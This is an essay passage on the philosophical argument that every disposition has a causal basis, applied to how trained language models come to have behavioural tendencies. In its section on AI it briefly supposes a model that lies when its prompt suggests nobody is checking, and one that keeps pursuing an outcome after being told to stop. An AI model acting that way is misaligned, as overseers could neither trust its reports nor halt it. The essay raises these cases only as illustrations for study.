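# The Prior–Pargetter–Jackson argument that every disposition has a causal basis, and its application to trained neural networks

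## What dispositions, causal bases and trained networks are

Prior, Pargetter and Jackson (1982) argued in *Three theses about dispositions*, a paper in metaphysics, that every disposition has a causal basis. A disposition is a property that something has when it would respond in a certain way to a certain stimulus. For example, fragile things break when something strikes them, and sugar dissolves in water. A causal basis is the property that, together with the stimulus, would cause the response. The causal basis of a glass's fragility is roughly the way its molecules bond to one another.

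The argument is relevant to artificial intelligence because people describe AI models largely in terms of dispositions. They say that a model tends to refuse dangerous requests, flatters its users, or would deceive its developers if it had the chance. If the argument applies to AI models, then whenever such a description is true, the disposition has a causal basis that researchers can look for.

### A glass that nobody strikes

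A wine glass that stands in a cupboard for ten years and then melts in a furnace is fragile all those years, even though nothing ever strikes it and it never breaks. Fragility is the disposition, the glass is its bearer, striking is its stimulus, and breaking is its manifestation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) makes the general claim that nothing in an object's actual behaviour seems necessary for it to have its dispositions.

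The unstruck glass would have broken if something had struck it. This conditional needs qualifying because, as McKitrick (1999) notes in *The Metaphysics of Dispositions*, a fragile glass survives a tap with a feather. Philosophers have also devised harder cases, in which something removes the disposition just as the stimulus arrives (a fink) or blocks the manifestation while the disposition remains (a mask, such as packing material round the glass).

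The stimulus usually includes more than the most noticeable event. McKitrick also counts background conditions such as temperature and gravity. She adds that the manifestation can occur outside the thing that has the disposition. When something is provocative, for example, the effect occurs in whoever it provokes.

Everyday words for dispositions, such as "fragile", often don't specify a stimulus or a manifestation. It is unclear, for example, whether twisting counts as a stimulus for fragility, or splintering as a manifestation of it. Philosophers therefore often use explicit phrases such as "the disposition to break when struck", and treat the question of which of these an ordinary word stands for as a separate one.

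### The causal basis

When a blow bends a glass, it strains the bonds between the molecules. Some of the bonds break and set off a chain reaction that shatters the glass. On McKitrick's account, the causal basis of the glass's fragility is the type of bonding between its molecules.

Prior and colleagues give a stricter definition (p. 251). Let D be a disposition with characteristic stimulus S and characteristic manifestation M. A causal basis for D is a property, or a complex of properties, that in combination with S is "a causally operative sufficient condition" for M. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "sufficient" means that, given the laws of nature, anything that has the property and undergoes S must exhibit M. "Operative" means that the property must also help produce M. Every glass in a set may have both the brittle bonding and a green tint, but the tint plays no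 part in causing them to break.

So far the definition covers only what Prior and colleagues call "surefire" dispositions, those that never fail to manifest when the stimulus occurs. For probabilistic dispositions, they add that the basis must be causally sufficient for the relevant *chance* of the manifestation. Suppose a device has a 0.3 chance of flashing whenever someone presses its button, and nothing in the device or the world determines beforehand which presses will produce a flash. The device's make-up and the press are together sufficient for the 0.3 chance, which is all the definition requires, though not for the flash itself. Prior and colleagues therefore extend their claim to irreducibly probabilistic dispositions.

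The same disposition can have different causal bases in different objects. McKitrick's example is a crystal wine glass and an eggshell, which are both fragile although their structures have little in common. A single property can also be the basis of several dispositions, in which case it is called a common basis. For example, conducting electricity and conducting heat are different dispositions, but the same feature of a metal is responsible for both. Altering a common basis alters all the dispositions that depend on it.

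### Ryle and Armstrong

Before 1982, philosophers disagreed about whether attributing a disposition to a thing describes anything inside it. Ryle (1949), in *The Concept of Mind*, held that it does not. He rejected the picture of the mind as a hidden place where ghostly events cause our visible actions, and instead treated skills, beliefs and character traits as dispositions. He wrote that to have a disposition is "not to be in a particular state"; it is only to be liable to change in a certain way when a certain condition comes about.

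Ryle illustrates how this is meant to work with a soldier who hits the bull's eye. To find out whether it was luck or skill, we watch whether he hits the target again when the wind strengthens, and listen to the advice he gives the man next to him, rather than look for an inner event behind the shot. If we conclude that he has the skill, we are justified in making predictions. Ryle calls sentences that justify such inferences "inference tickets", a phrase that *Ryle and Behaviorism* (2012) identifies as the key to his analysis. Someone who knows that a pane is brittle may infer "it broke" from "a stone hit it" without having any opinion about what glass consists of. In *Re-Introducing The Concept of Mind*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett compares this to money, since a person can know everything worth knowing about bank balances without knowing how banks maintain them.

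In *A Materialist Theory of the Mind* (1968), Armstrong distinguished his theory from behaviourism, a view commonly attributed to Ryle, by its account of dispositions. *Dispositions, states and causes*, an article in *Analysis*, sets out his position. To have a disposition is to be in a state that causes the disposition's manifestations, or would cause them if there were any. It must be possible, at least in principle, to describe this state without using dispositional words. A particular object's disposition is that state. Armstrong therefore largely rejected a deep division between dispositions and categorical properties, which are properties such as shape that are not defined by what their bearer would do. By 1973, as McKitrick reports, he was calling it a "verbal distinction that cuts no ontological ice".

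Ryle and Armstrong disagree partly about meaning, and there Ryle has a good case. People called glass brittle long before anyone knew about molecular bonds, and they were not guessing at chemistry. Armstrong's case is stronger on what the world must contain. If a glass and a steel cup sit side by side in a cupboard and nobody ever touches them, their histories match, but only the glass is fragile. It is hard to believe that nothing in their present make-up accounts for the difference. A follower of Ryle can accept this and still insist that their make-up is not part of what "fragile" means.

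Prior and colleagues agree with Armstrong that every disposition has a causal basis (the causal thesis), but unlike him they hold that a disposition and its basis are different properties (the distinctness thesis). They also hold that the basis causes the manifestation and the disposition does not (the impotence thesis). Petersson (1999) uses their paper directly against Ryle, arguing that whoever calls a thing fragile claims to know something about its inner nature. Owens (2014) denies that we ascribe dispositions by picking out internal states, although he thinks, against Ryle, that such ascriptions can explain causally. The causal thesis does not depend on who is right about this, since a thing may have a causal basis for its behaviour whether or not our words refer to it.

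### How a trained network produces output

A neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another by a great many simple steps. Its smallest working part, a unit, multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and applies a fixed function to the total. Suppose a unit has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, with weights 2 and −1, and gives as its output

max(0, 2x₁ − x₂).

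For the inputs 3 and 4, the output is 2. For the inputs 1 and 4, the total is −2, so the output is 0. The unit's outputs, which are its activations, changed with the input while its weights stayed the same. Even a unit this simple has dispositions it may never manifest. For example, it is disposed to give 10 for the inputs 5 and 0, whether or not anyone ever enters them.

Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, have billions of weights in many layers. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The program looks up a list of numbers for each token, and each layer computes new lists from the previous ones, in part by combining information from different places in the text. One run through all the layers is a forward pass. It ends with a score z for every token in the model's vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities for the next token:

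pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T).

T is the temperature, a setting the operator chooses. If the vocabulary had only three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at T = 1, and about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 at T = 0.5. Lowering the temperature makes the highest-scoring token more probable.

After the forward pass, a separate step chooses the next token, either by taking the most probable one or by drawing one at random according to the probabilities. The chosen token joins the text, and the next forward pass begins. A 500-token answer takes 500 of these rounds.

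Training sets the weights. The developer starts from random values, runs the network on existing text, compares its probabilities with the token that came next, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made that token more probable. After repeating this a vast number of times, the developer trains the network in further rounds that favour answers people or other programs rate highly. Ordinary use doesn't change the weights, but the network computes new activations for every input.

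A disposition we ascribe to a trained network may belong to the weights and the fixed arithmetic that uses them, or to the whole deployed system, which also includes the rule for choosing tokens, the instructions that the operator puts before each conversation, and any filters or tools. The choice matters because the two can have different kinds of disposition. In the three-token example, the weights and the arithmetic on paper always yield the same scores for the same input, which is a surefire disposition. A system that draws its tokens at random has only a probabilistic disposition to print the highest-scoring token, with a chance of about 0.67 at T = 1.

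### The question for AI

Suppose a model answers honestly in almost every test but reliably gives false answers when its prompt contains signs that nobody is checking. Another model might refuse a certain kind of request, or keep working toward some outcome after its user has told it to stop. Must something in the model explain such a pattern, and if so, how much do we learn from knowing that?

The first of these questions is harder to answer than it looks, because ordinary words for dispositions are vague. "Deceptive" is as vague about stimulus and manifestation as "fragile", and probably more so. Ryle pointed out that many dispositions have no single typical exercise. His example was Jane Austen, who had to describe what her heroine did, said and felt in a thousand different situations to show her particular kind of pride. A tendency to deceive may likewise include outright lies, omissions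 and misleading emphasis. It is an open question whether they all share one causal basis or each has its own.

An old complaint about explanations that appeal to dispositions is that they are uninformative. Friend and Kimpton-Nye illustrate it with opium in *Dispositions and Powers* (2023). Saying that a medicine makes people drowsy because it is soporific tells us very little, since "soporific" just means that it has this effect. We learn more from being told that the medicine is an opioid, with properties that chemists can discover and study. Saying that a model misled its user because it is deceptive tells us just as little as calling the medicine soporific. If the causal thesis is true, we may be able to give a more informative explanation by finding the basis of the model's deceptiveness, but the thesis guarantees less about that basis than one might hope.

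The causal basis of a disposition can itself be a disposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reads the 1982 definition as allowing this, though Bauer, in *Four Theories of Pure Dispositions*, reads the paper as requiring categorical properties. The wider reading fits the wording better, because the definition doesn't restrict the kind of property. It also avoids a problem with physics, where even charge and mass appear to be dispositional, as Mumford remarks in *Dispositions* (1998). A network weight is also dispositional. A weight of 2, for example, is physically a pattern of charge in a memory chip, and it counts as the number 2 only because the circuits are disposed to treat it that way.

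The basis also doesn't have to be local. The definition allows a complex of properties, and the bonding that makes a glass fragile runs all through the glass. Similarly, the basis of a network's disposition to lie under certain conditions could be a relation among millions of weights in every layer, with no single part that an engineer could remove. Some of the basis might even lie outside the object that has the disposition. A property is intrinsic if it depends only on what the thing itself is like, and extrinsic if it also depends on the thing's surroundings. McKitrick argues that some dispositions are extrinsic, since a vulnerable object stops being vulnerable when someone builds a fortress around it, although nothing in the object has changed.

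Finally, the basis may be unintelligible to us. The definition requires a property to suffice for the manifestation and help produce it, but doesn't require that anyone could recognise the property or describe it in a sentence. Developers of open models publish every weight, so anyone can download a file containing whatever in the network disposes it to lie or to refuse. But looking at the numbers in that file is far from enough to tell whether the model would lie or refuse.

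## The 1982 argument, step by step

Prior and colleagues argue for the causal thesis by dividing all possible worlds into deterministic and indeterministic ones. A world is deterministic if its laws of nature and its state at one time fix everything that happens afterwards, and indeterministic otherwise. They argue first that every disposition in a deterministic world has a causal basis, and then that the same holds in indeterministic worlds. Since every possible world is one or the other, they conclude that every possible disposition has a causal basis.

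McKitrick quotes the passage about deterministic worlds at length, and steps 1 to 6 below follow it closely. The part about indeterministic worlds is harder to recover from the later literature. McKitrick quotes little of it because she thinks the argument already has problems before that point. Petersson paraphrases it in a Swedish article about desires, *Om begreppet "disposition" och dispositionella analyser av önskningar* (1999), possibly with additions of his own. Steps 7 to 11 are therefore a reconstruction that starts from the 1982 definition of a causal basis for a chance.

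### What "would" means

The argument depends on the claim that a glass would break if something knocked it, which may never happen. Philosophers often explain such claims using possible worlds. A possible world is a complete way things could have been, and the actual world is one of them. On this account, "if C were the case, E would be the case" is true when E holds in the closest worlds where C holds, meaning those most similar to the actual world.

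Suppose a glass, A, stands untouched in a cupboard at noon. In many possible worlds, somebody's elbow knocks A at noon. In some of these, a quilt surrounds the glass, or the laws of nature are different and glass bounces. Those worlds don't count, because they differ from ours more than the knock requires. In the worlds that count, A is just as it is in our world and in the same place, but an elbow knocks it.

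If A breaks in all of those worlds, it is true that A would break. If it breaks in some and survives in others, it is false that A would break and false that A would survive. We can say only that it might break. If somebody does knock A at noon, the actual world is the closest one, so we only have to look at whether A breaks.

"Similar" is vague, and philosophers disagree about how to weigh one kind of similarity against another. The only assumption about similarity the argument needs is that, other things being equal, a world with our laws is more similar to ours than a world with different laws.

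### Deterministic worlds

Let A be a glass, t a time, and δ the short interval that a glass takes to break.

1. If A is fragile, then if something knocked A at t, A would break at t + δ.
2. The closest worlds in which something knocks A at t have the same laws as our world. So if our world is deterministic, they are deterministic too.
3. In each of those worlds, the laws and the earlier state of the world either guarantee that A breaks or guarantee that it does not.
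4. If they guarantee that A does not break, A is not fragile.
5. If they guarantee that A breaks, some earlier condition is causally sufficient for the breaking and operative in producing it.
6. So if A is fragile and our world is deterministic, A has a causal basis for its fragility.

Step 1 connects "A is fragile" with the conditional "A would break if something knocked it." Without this connection, what happens to A in other worlds would be irrelevant to whether A is fragile in ours. McKitrick reads Prior and colleagues as defining fragility by this conditional, which makes the two statements equivalent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this sort of equivalence the simple conditional analysis.

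The argument needs only one direction of the equivalence, from fragility to the conditional. The other direction fails in cases that philosophers call mimicking. In Mark Johnston's example, which the encyclopedia retells, an angel would shatter a sturdy gold chalice if anyone dropped it, even though the chalice isn't fragile. The encyclopedia lists the 1982 paper among the works that discuss mimicking, so Prior and colleagues probably did not mean to rely on that direction. The direction they do need is also disputed. David Lewis, in *Finkish Dispositions* (1997), considers the whole simple analysis refuted by cases in which the stimulus itself adds or removes the disposition.

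Step 2 is needed because nobody knocks A in our world. If our world is deterministic, its past and laws fix everything that happens in it, but A doesn't break in it. The argument therefore needs determinism to hold in the worlds where A is knocked. Prior and colleagues think it does, because a change of laws would be "a gratuitous departure from actuality". Someone's elbow would have to move differently to knock A, but that doesn't require different laws. However, if two worlds obey the same deterministic laws without exception, they can't be exactly alike until just before noon and then differ. A world where A is knocked at noon therefore also differs from ours at earlier times, perhaps more than one would expect.

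Step 3 rules out any case in which it is left open whether A breaks, but it applies to each of the closest worlds separately. A may break in one of these worlds, where the elbow hits it hard, and survive in another, where the elbow only brushes it. It is then false that A would break, so by step 1 A isn't fragile, which seems the wrong verdict on an ordinary wine glass. The argument therefore works best if we specify the stimulus narrowly, for example as a knock of a certain force.

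Step 4 follows from step 1. If A survives in the closest worlds, it is false that A would break, so A isn't fragile. A fragile glass must therefore fall under the other possibility in step 3.

The argument depends most on step 5. Prior and colleagues say it follows from determinism, and part of it clearly does. If determinism is true, the whole state of the world just before the breaking, together with the laws, guarantees that A breaks, so the breaking has a sufficient condition. It is less clear that determinism also implies that there is an operative one, meaning one that helps to produce the breaking. The whole state of the world includes the colour of the cupboard and the weather on Neptune, which presumably contribute nothing to the breaking. McKitrick argues that step 5 needs the further principle that every event has a cause.

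Step 6 applies the definition of a causal basis. The condition in step 5 includes the knock, and subtracting the knock leaves whatever combined with it to break the glass. This remainder is a causal basis if it is a property of A and A also has it in our world, where nothing knocks A. The quoted passage moves from the operative condition to the basis without arguing for either assumption, and McKitrick questions both.

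### A glass that is sure to break

An invented law makes it easier to follow the steps. Suppose that in some deterministic world a glass breaks exactly when

F × d > 1,000,

where F is the force of the knock in newtons and d is the depth of the deepest scratch on the glass in micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre). Real glass also gets weaker as scratches get deeper, though the formula is different. Glass A has a scratch 20 micrometres deep. It stands in its cupboard at noon, and nobody touches it.

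We want to know whether A would break if something knocked it at noon with a force of 80 newtons. The closest worlds where this happens keep both the law and A's scratch, because changing either would be a further departure from actuality. In these worlds F × d is 80 × 20 = 1,600, so the law guarantees that A breaks. An 80-newton knock is enough to break a piece of glass with a 20-micrometre scratch. When we subtract the knock, we are left with the property of being a piece of glass with such a scratch. A has this property while it stands untouched in the cupboard, so it is a causal basis of A's disposition to break when knocked with a force of 80 newtons.

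Glass B, next to A, has a deepest scratch of 5 micrometres. For the same knock, F × d is only 400. The law guarantees that B survives, and by step 4 B doesn't have the disposition that A has.

The example also shows why the laws must stay the same. If the threshold in the closest worlds could be 2,000 instead of 1,000, A would survive the knock there, since 1,600 is below 2,000. We would then have to say that A lacks the disposition, although we changed only the law.

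The example makes step 6 easier than it would be with real laws. The invented law mentions only two quantities, one belonging to the glass and the other to the knock, so subtracting the knock is trivial. Real laws relate vast numbers of particles to one another, so it is much less obvious what remains when we subtract the knock, or whether all of it belongs to the glass.

Petersson presents the deterministic half by comparing two cases instead of possible worlds. A person walks on some ice, and it breaks. In a deterministic world, he writes, we cannot imagine that the ice holds in a second case if its molecular structure, the walker's weight and everything else are the same. If it did hold under a walker of the same weight, we would conclude that something inside the ice had changed. The same kind of inference would lead us to think that the ice had become less fragile. Petersson's version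 avoids the problem of which worlds are closest, but it starts from how we reason about ice, and people could reason this way even if some dispositions had no basis.

We can run the same six steps for any surefire disposition by replacing fragility, its stimulus and its manifestation. The steps don't depend on our own laws of nature either, since we can start from any deterministic world, take an object that has some disposition there, and measure closeness from that world. So if the steps are sound, they show that every surefire disposition has a basis in every deterministic world.

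### Indeterministic worlds

Prior and colleagues infer that "the problem cases for the Causal Thesis can only lie in indeterministic worlds" (p. 252). Step 3 can fail in such a world, because the laws and the state of the world at noon may not determine whether the glass breaks. In that case, neither step 4 nor step 5 applies. These cases matter because our world may be indeterministic. On the textbook interpretation of quantum mechanics, nothing determines beforehand when a radioactive atom will decay.

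Indeterminism offers a possible counterexample to the claim that every disposition has a causal basis. Prior and colleagues describe determinism as the view that "sufficiently alike repetitions must lead to the same result". If determinism is false, two glasses that are alike down to the last atom can receive exactly the same knock, and one can break while the other survives. The survivor has every property that the broken glass had before the knock. This might suggest that none of those properties was responsible for the breaking, and that the broken glass was disposed to break without having a causal basis for it.

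The 1982 definition blocks this conclusion, because for a probabilistic disposition it asks only for a basis of the chance. Both glasses were disposed to break with a certain chance, including the one that survived. What needs a basis is the chance, and the chance was the same for both. In steps, with p standing for the chance:

7. If A is disposed to break with chance p when something knocks it, then if something knocked A at t, A would have a chance p of breaking at t + δ.
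8. The closest worlds in which something knocks A at t have the same laws as our world, including any laws about chances.
9. In each of those worlds, the laws and the state of the world up to the knock fix the chance that A breaks, even if they do not fix whether it breaks.
10. So some condition, which includes the knock, is causally sufficient for the chance p.
11. So A has a property that, in combination with the knock, is causally sufficient for the chance p. This property is a causal basis.

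An indeterministic world can also contain surefire dispositions. If chance in a world affects only when certain atoms decay, a glass there may still be certain to break when knocked. Then p is 1, and the same steps apply.

Suppose we change the invented law so that a glass has a 0.3 chance of breaking when F × d is above 1,000, and no chance otherwise. Glasses G and H are exactly alike, each with a 20-micrometre scratch. Each receives a knock of 80 newtons, so F × d is 1,600 for both. G breaks and H survives.

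Nothing explains why G broke and H did not, because the outcome was undetermined. But the depth of the scratch explains why each had a 0.3 chance of breaking, when glass B, with its 5-micrometre scratch, would have had none. A causal basis has to account for that difference in chance. G and H have the same basis, even though only G broke.

A long run of survivals wouldn't refute this either. If ten glasses exactly like G each receive the same knock, the chance that all ten survive is 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.028. That outcome is improbable but consistent with the laws, and all ten glasses would still have had the disposition and its basis.

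The causal thesis is weaker for such glasses than for those in a deterministic world. The basis of a surefire disposition, together with the knock, explains why the glass broke, whereas the basis of a 0.3 chance of breaking explains only why the glass had that chance. The thesis was never a guarantee that everything a thing does can be explained. A chance also may not be the kind of thing that can have a cause, since it isn't an event like a breaking. The definition partly avoids this problem by requiring a condition that suffices for the chance, but that condition must still be *causally* sufficient.

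Petersson's argument for indeterministic worlds is about prediction. In his example, we know that a piece of ice broke under a walker, and that a second piece has the same inner structure, with everything else equal. He argues that it would be unreasonable to ignore the first case when estimating the risk that the second piece will break. He thinks the first case is relevant only because we take fragility to depend on an inner property with a causal role, and have been told that this property is the same in both cases.

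Suppose we think ice of this structure is equally likely to have a 0.1 or a 0.3 chance of breaking under a walker. Before anyone has walked on it, we estimate the risk as the average, 0.2. When the first piece breaks, the probability that the true chance is 0.3 rises from one half to three quarters, because a break is three times as probable if the chance is 0.3 as if it is 0.1. Our estimate for the second piece becomes 0.75 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.25. If the two pieces had unrelated structures, the first break would give us no reason to raise our estimate for the second.

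This is good evidence that people treat the ice's chance of breaking as linked to its structure. It does not prove that a chance must always be linked to some structure, as the causal thesis requires. Steps 7 to 11 are more direct, and the question there is whether to accept step 9.

Step 9 assumes that if the laws don't settle whether A breaks, they at least settle how probable its breaking is. McKitrick observes that the indeterministic worlds Prior and colleagues discuss seem to be ones in which events have probabilistic causes. There might also be worlds in which some events have no causes at all, and neither half of the argument deals with those. Suppose a device in such a world lights up whenever someone presses its button, but no law connects the two events and no chance governs them. A defender of the causal thesis could say that the device isn't disposed to light up and that its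 perfect record is a coincidence. That seems reasonable after ten presses, but after ten million most of us would insist that the device has the disposition.

Chances may also exist in deterministic worlds, as Glynn argues in *Deterministic Chance*. He says that sciences other than fundamental physics can have probabilistic laws even in such worlds, and that the probabilities in these laws play the part of real chances as well as expressing our ignorance. Under the first invented law, glass A breaks whenever the force of the knock exceeds 50 newtons. If kitchen knocks are spread evenly between 15 and 65 newtons, A breaks in 30 per cent of them, although the laws determine each outcome. A kitchen scientist who never measures forces might state it as a law that glasses like A have a 0.3 chance of breaking when knocked.

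If Glynn is right, deterministic worlds can contain probabilistic dispositions too. This does little to weaken the argument, since steps 7 to 11 don't require the world to be indeterministic. But in the kitchen example, the 0.3 chance of breaking depends on how hard people knock things as well as on the scratch. If the knocks were spread evenly between 40 and 90 newtons, the same glass would break in 80 per cent of them. The scratch and the fact that the glass is knocked are therefore not sufficient for the chance, so either the stimulus or the basis has to include how hard people in the kitchen tend to knock things.

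### The scope of the conclusion

According to McKitrick, Prior and colleagues mean the causal thesis to apply to all possible dispositions, not just actual ones. This makes it easier to refute, because one coherent description of a disposition without a basis would be enough, however strange the world in which it occurs. Even a complete survey of actual dispositions couldn't establish the thesis. McKitrick defends the possibility of dispositions without a basis in *The bare metaphysical possibility of bare dispositions* (2003). A more modest claim, that every disposition has a basis in worlds with laws like ours, would avoid many of the counterexamples that philosophers invent and would be enough for most purposes outside metaphysics.

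The argument is also an existence proof. Mathematicians can prove that the equation x⁵ + x = 1 has a solution between 0 and 1 without finding it. The left side is 0 when x is 0 and 2 when x is 1, and since it changes without jumps, it must equal 1 somewhere in between. Similarly, if steps 1 to 6 are sound, they establish that a fragile glass has some property that would help break it, but they don't identify that property. In the example of glass A, we could name the property only because we had made up the law.

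The steps concern one object at one time. They show that each fragile thing has some property that serves as a basis whenever it is fragile, but not that all fragile things share a basis, or even that one thing keeps the same basis over time. A glass might be fragile in January because of a scratch on its rim and, after someone polishes the rim and drops the glass, fragile in June because of a crack in its stem. We would have to run the argument separately for each month.

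Prior and colleagues also write that they have not argued that the basis is categorical or intrinsic, "only that it exists" (p. 253). This confirms that Bauer's reading is too narrow, because it requires categorical properties. In Petersson's example, the basis of the ice's fragility might itself be a disposition of the ice's tiny components to separate under certain changes around them.

If the basis of a disposition is another disposition, the causal thesis implies that the second disposition also has a basis, and so on. The series may end in a categorical property such as shape, or it may continue without end, and the argument gives no reason to prefer either. The series could also end in a disposition that is its own basis, which Prior and colleagues exclude only with their separate distinctness thesis.

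The argument doesn't show that the basis is intrinsic. Suppose the invented law applied only in damp air, and glass never broke in dry air. If we subtract the knock from the condition that suffices for A's breaking, we are left with a scratch of a certain depth *and* damp air around the glass. Being surrounded by damp air is a property of A only in the loose sense in which living next to a bakery is a property of a person. We could make the basis intrinsic by counting the damp air as a background condition in the stimulus. But steps 1 to 11 don't determine where to draw the line between stimulus and basis, or guarantee that any property of the glass will be left in the basis. Petersson therefore claims more than the argument establishes when he calls the basis "internal".

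## Whether determinism puts the cause inside the object

In a deterministic world, the past and the laws of nature guarantee that glass A breaks when something knocks it hard enough. For the causal thesis to be true, A must also have a property that would help cause the breaking. To derive the thesis from determinism, we have to show that the breaking has a cause, that the cause lies at least partly in A, and that A already has the relevant property while it is untouched. McKitrick objects to all three steps. The argument's starting point is also in dispute, since a fragile glass would not always break if something knocked it.

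### Laws without causes

Prior and colleagues take determinism to mean that like conditions always lead to like results. McKitrick replies that results could repeat even if nothing caused them. She also considers David Lewis's more careful definition, on which a world is deterministic if its laws never allow two worlds to be exactly alike up to some time and then differ. That limits which histories are lawful, but it doesn't mention causes either.

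In an imaginary world with two clocks, it is a law that the second clock strikes one second after the first, though no signal or mechanism connects them. Once the first has struck, the law guarantees that the second will, and anyone who knows the law can predict it. But the law doesn't entail that the first stroke, or anything else, causes the second clock to strike. McKitrick thinks there could be worlds where events follow one another by law but nothing causes them.

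A defender of the argument might hold that to cause an event is simply to be part of an earlier condition that guarantees it, given the laws. Then the first stroke does cause the second, and every event in a deterministic world has a cause, except perhaps the very first. But under this theory, too many things qualify as causes. A falling barometer needle may be part of a condition that guarantees a storm, yet it does nothing to produce the storm. Prior and colleagues can't accept the needle as a cause, because they require the condition to be operative as well as sufficient.

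The argument therefore needs a separate principle that every event has a cause. McKitrick doesn't think the omission is disastrous, and allows that "perhaps that will do" if the argument works for all worlds where every event has a cause. That would probably be enough for questions about glasses, but Prior and colleagues claim that every *possible* disposition has a basis, and the world of the two clocks seems possible.

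### A cause outside the glass

McKitrick considers the next gap more serious. On her reading of the 1982 definition, a causal basis must be a property of the object that has the disposition. But even if A's breaking has an operative sufficient condition, the argument so far allows the whole condition to lie outside A, in its surroundings or its past.

The philosopher J. L. Mackie described a case of this kind, which Hoffman sets out and tries to answer in *Must Dispositions Have a Basis?*. Two glasses are intrinsically alike, but when somebody strikes them equally hard, one breaks and the other doesn't. The difference comes from how they were made, even though this left no trace in the glass, so the past acts directly on the present across a gap in time.

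Lewis's definition of determinism allows this very strange case because it compares whole histories up to a time, and the two glasses have different histories. A stricter definition, which requires the state of the world at a single moment to fix what follows, would exclude it. So whether the argument can ignore such glasses depends on which kind of determinism its defenders assume.

Hoffman holds that every disposition has a basis in the intrinsic character of the thing that has it. He replies that Mackie's glasses have the *same* disposition, which is to break when struck if made by a certain method. He counts the method of manufacture among the circumstances that trigger the disposition, and one glass can never be in those circumstances because it has already been made another way. Hoffman admits that this is peculiar, but blames the assumption that the past can act across a gap.

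His reply is consistent, but it is weak because it can be used against any outside factor. Suppose that in some world every solid object, even a steel cup, shatters when knocked in damp air. We can include the damp air in the stimulus and say that a glass there is disposed to break when knocked in damp air. This saves the thesis for the glass, but the only basis left in the glass is its solidity, which doesn't distinguish it from a steel cup.

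In another of Mackie's cases, nothing, not even their histories, explains why one of the two glasses would have broken and the other survived at any time since their manufacture. Hoffman answers that there could be a law about one particular glass, and that being *that very glass* could count as an intrinsic characteristic. Prior and colleagues don't need this answer, because like conditions lead to unlike results in this case, which violates their own description of determinism. Lewis's definition, however, permits laws that single out individuals.

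Prior and colleagues have a simpler reply to the whole objection, which is that they had not argued for an intrinsic basis, so a relation between A and something else would satisfy them. If a spirit in the next room breaks A whenever something knocks it, A has the property of being near such a spirit. But properties of this sort are trivially easy to have. When it rains in Oslo, every glass in the world has the property of existing while it rains in Oslo. If relations like these can be bases, an outside cause always supplies one, and we learn nothing about the glass from the causal thesis. If they can't, Prior and colleagues have not shown that there is a basis, because determinism on its own doesn't put the cause inside the object.

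### The struck glass and the untouched glass

The operative condition in step 5 belongs to a world where something knocks A, which doesn't happen in ours. McKitrick points out that even if we learn something about A's properties in that world, it is unclear what follows about A's properties in ours.

Under the invented law from the earlier example, a glass breaks when F × d is above 1,000, where F is the force in newtons and d is the depth of the scratch in micrometres. Let C be a glass without a scratch. In the closest world where somebody knocks C, that person is wearing a diamond ring, which cuts a scratch 20 micrometres deep and then presses on it with a force of 80 newtons. F × d is now 1,600, so C breaks. Taking the force away from the condition that broke C leaves the 20-micrometre scratch. But C has no scratch in our world, so the scratch can't be the basis of anything C is disposed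 to do now.

The natural reply is to look for the basis in what the object was like before the stimulus reached it. Just before the diamond touched C, C's surface was soft enough for a diamond to cut. C has the same soft surface in our world, and this surface, together with everything the hand then did, was enough to break it. The reply works if the object was then just as it is in our world. This is a reasonable assumption about the closest worlds, since changing the glass as well as knocking it would be a further departure from actuality, but it concerns particular facts and goes beyond assuming that the laws stay the same.

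The reply is less convincing when the basis is a relation. To bring an elbow into contact with A, we have to change some of A's relations to other things, and one of those might be the basis. Hauska (2008), in *In defence of causal bases*, notes that an object might keep an extrinsic property even if different things now stood in the right relation to it. For example, a house is still under guard after a new guard relieves the old one. So relations can survive the change from one world to another, but we have to check each case.

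Hauska also observes that the 1982 definition doesn't specify the world in which the basis must operate. Judging by the argument, it seems to be the closest world where the stimulus occurs. An object therefore has its disposition in one world, while the property that would explain it operates in another. This is usually harmless, but it causes trouble when the stimulus changes the object.

### The electro-fink

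In 1994 the philosopher C. B. Martin published an example of this kind, a device he called an electro-fink. A wire counts as live if it is disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two ways the device can work.

On its ordinary cycle, the electro-fink is attached to a dead wire. It detects when a conductor is about to touch the wire and makes the wire live just in time for electricity to flow. The conditional "if a conductor touched the wire, the wire would conduct" is therefore true throughout, even though the wire is dead and lacks the disposition to conduct as long as nothing touches it.

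On the reverse cycle, the device is connected to a live wire. When a conductor touches the wire, the device instantly makes it dead, so no electricity flows. Until then the wire had the disposition, because it was live, even though the conditional that electricity would flow if a conductor touched it was false.

Only the reverse cycle harms the 1982 argument, because the argument infers the conditional from the disposition, never the reverse. For the live wire, step 1 is false, and step 4 leads to the conclusion that the wire isn't live. Hauska says one can argue that finks also threaten the 1982 idea of a causal basis. In the closest world where a conductor touches the wire, no electricity flows, so no property of the wire is operative in making it flow. If a basis has to operate in that world, this live wire has none, even though an engineer could explain why it is live.

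A sceptic might object that if the device takes a moment to react, electricity flows for that moment and the conditional is true after all, and that if it reacts instantly, the example is too far from ordinary experience for us to trust our judgement about it. Lewis replies in *Finkish Dispositions* that some manifestations take time to complete. Suppose the manifestation is a flow of 1,000 watts for one second, and the device cuts the current after a thirtieth of a second. The current starts, but the manifestation never occurs. Fast circuit-breakers work this way, and many houses have them.

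Lewis nevertheless thinks that the flaw in the 1982 argument "is not a serious one." Most fragile things that are struck do break, and most that are never struck would have broken if they had been. So we must suppose that most such breakings have causes. This is a good reason to expect that most dispositions have causal bases, but it doesn't prove that every disposition has one.

Finks are not evidence against the causal thesis. In another of Lewis's examples, a sorcerer watches over a fragile glass, ready to cast a spell that makes it tough if anything strikes it. *Lewis' conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised* explains that to save the glass, he would have to change the property that would interact with the blow to break it. That property is the basis of the glass's fragility. So the most natural account of what a fink does already includes a causal basis, which the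 fink removes. In *Unfinkable dispositions*, Handfield suggests that dispositions without a localised basis may be immune to finks, and that the simple conditional may be correct for them. If so, the conditional premise may be safest where there is no particular part of the object to search for the basis.

### A padded glass

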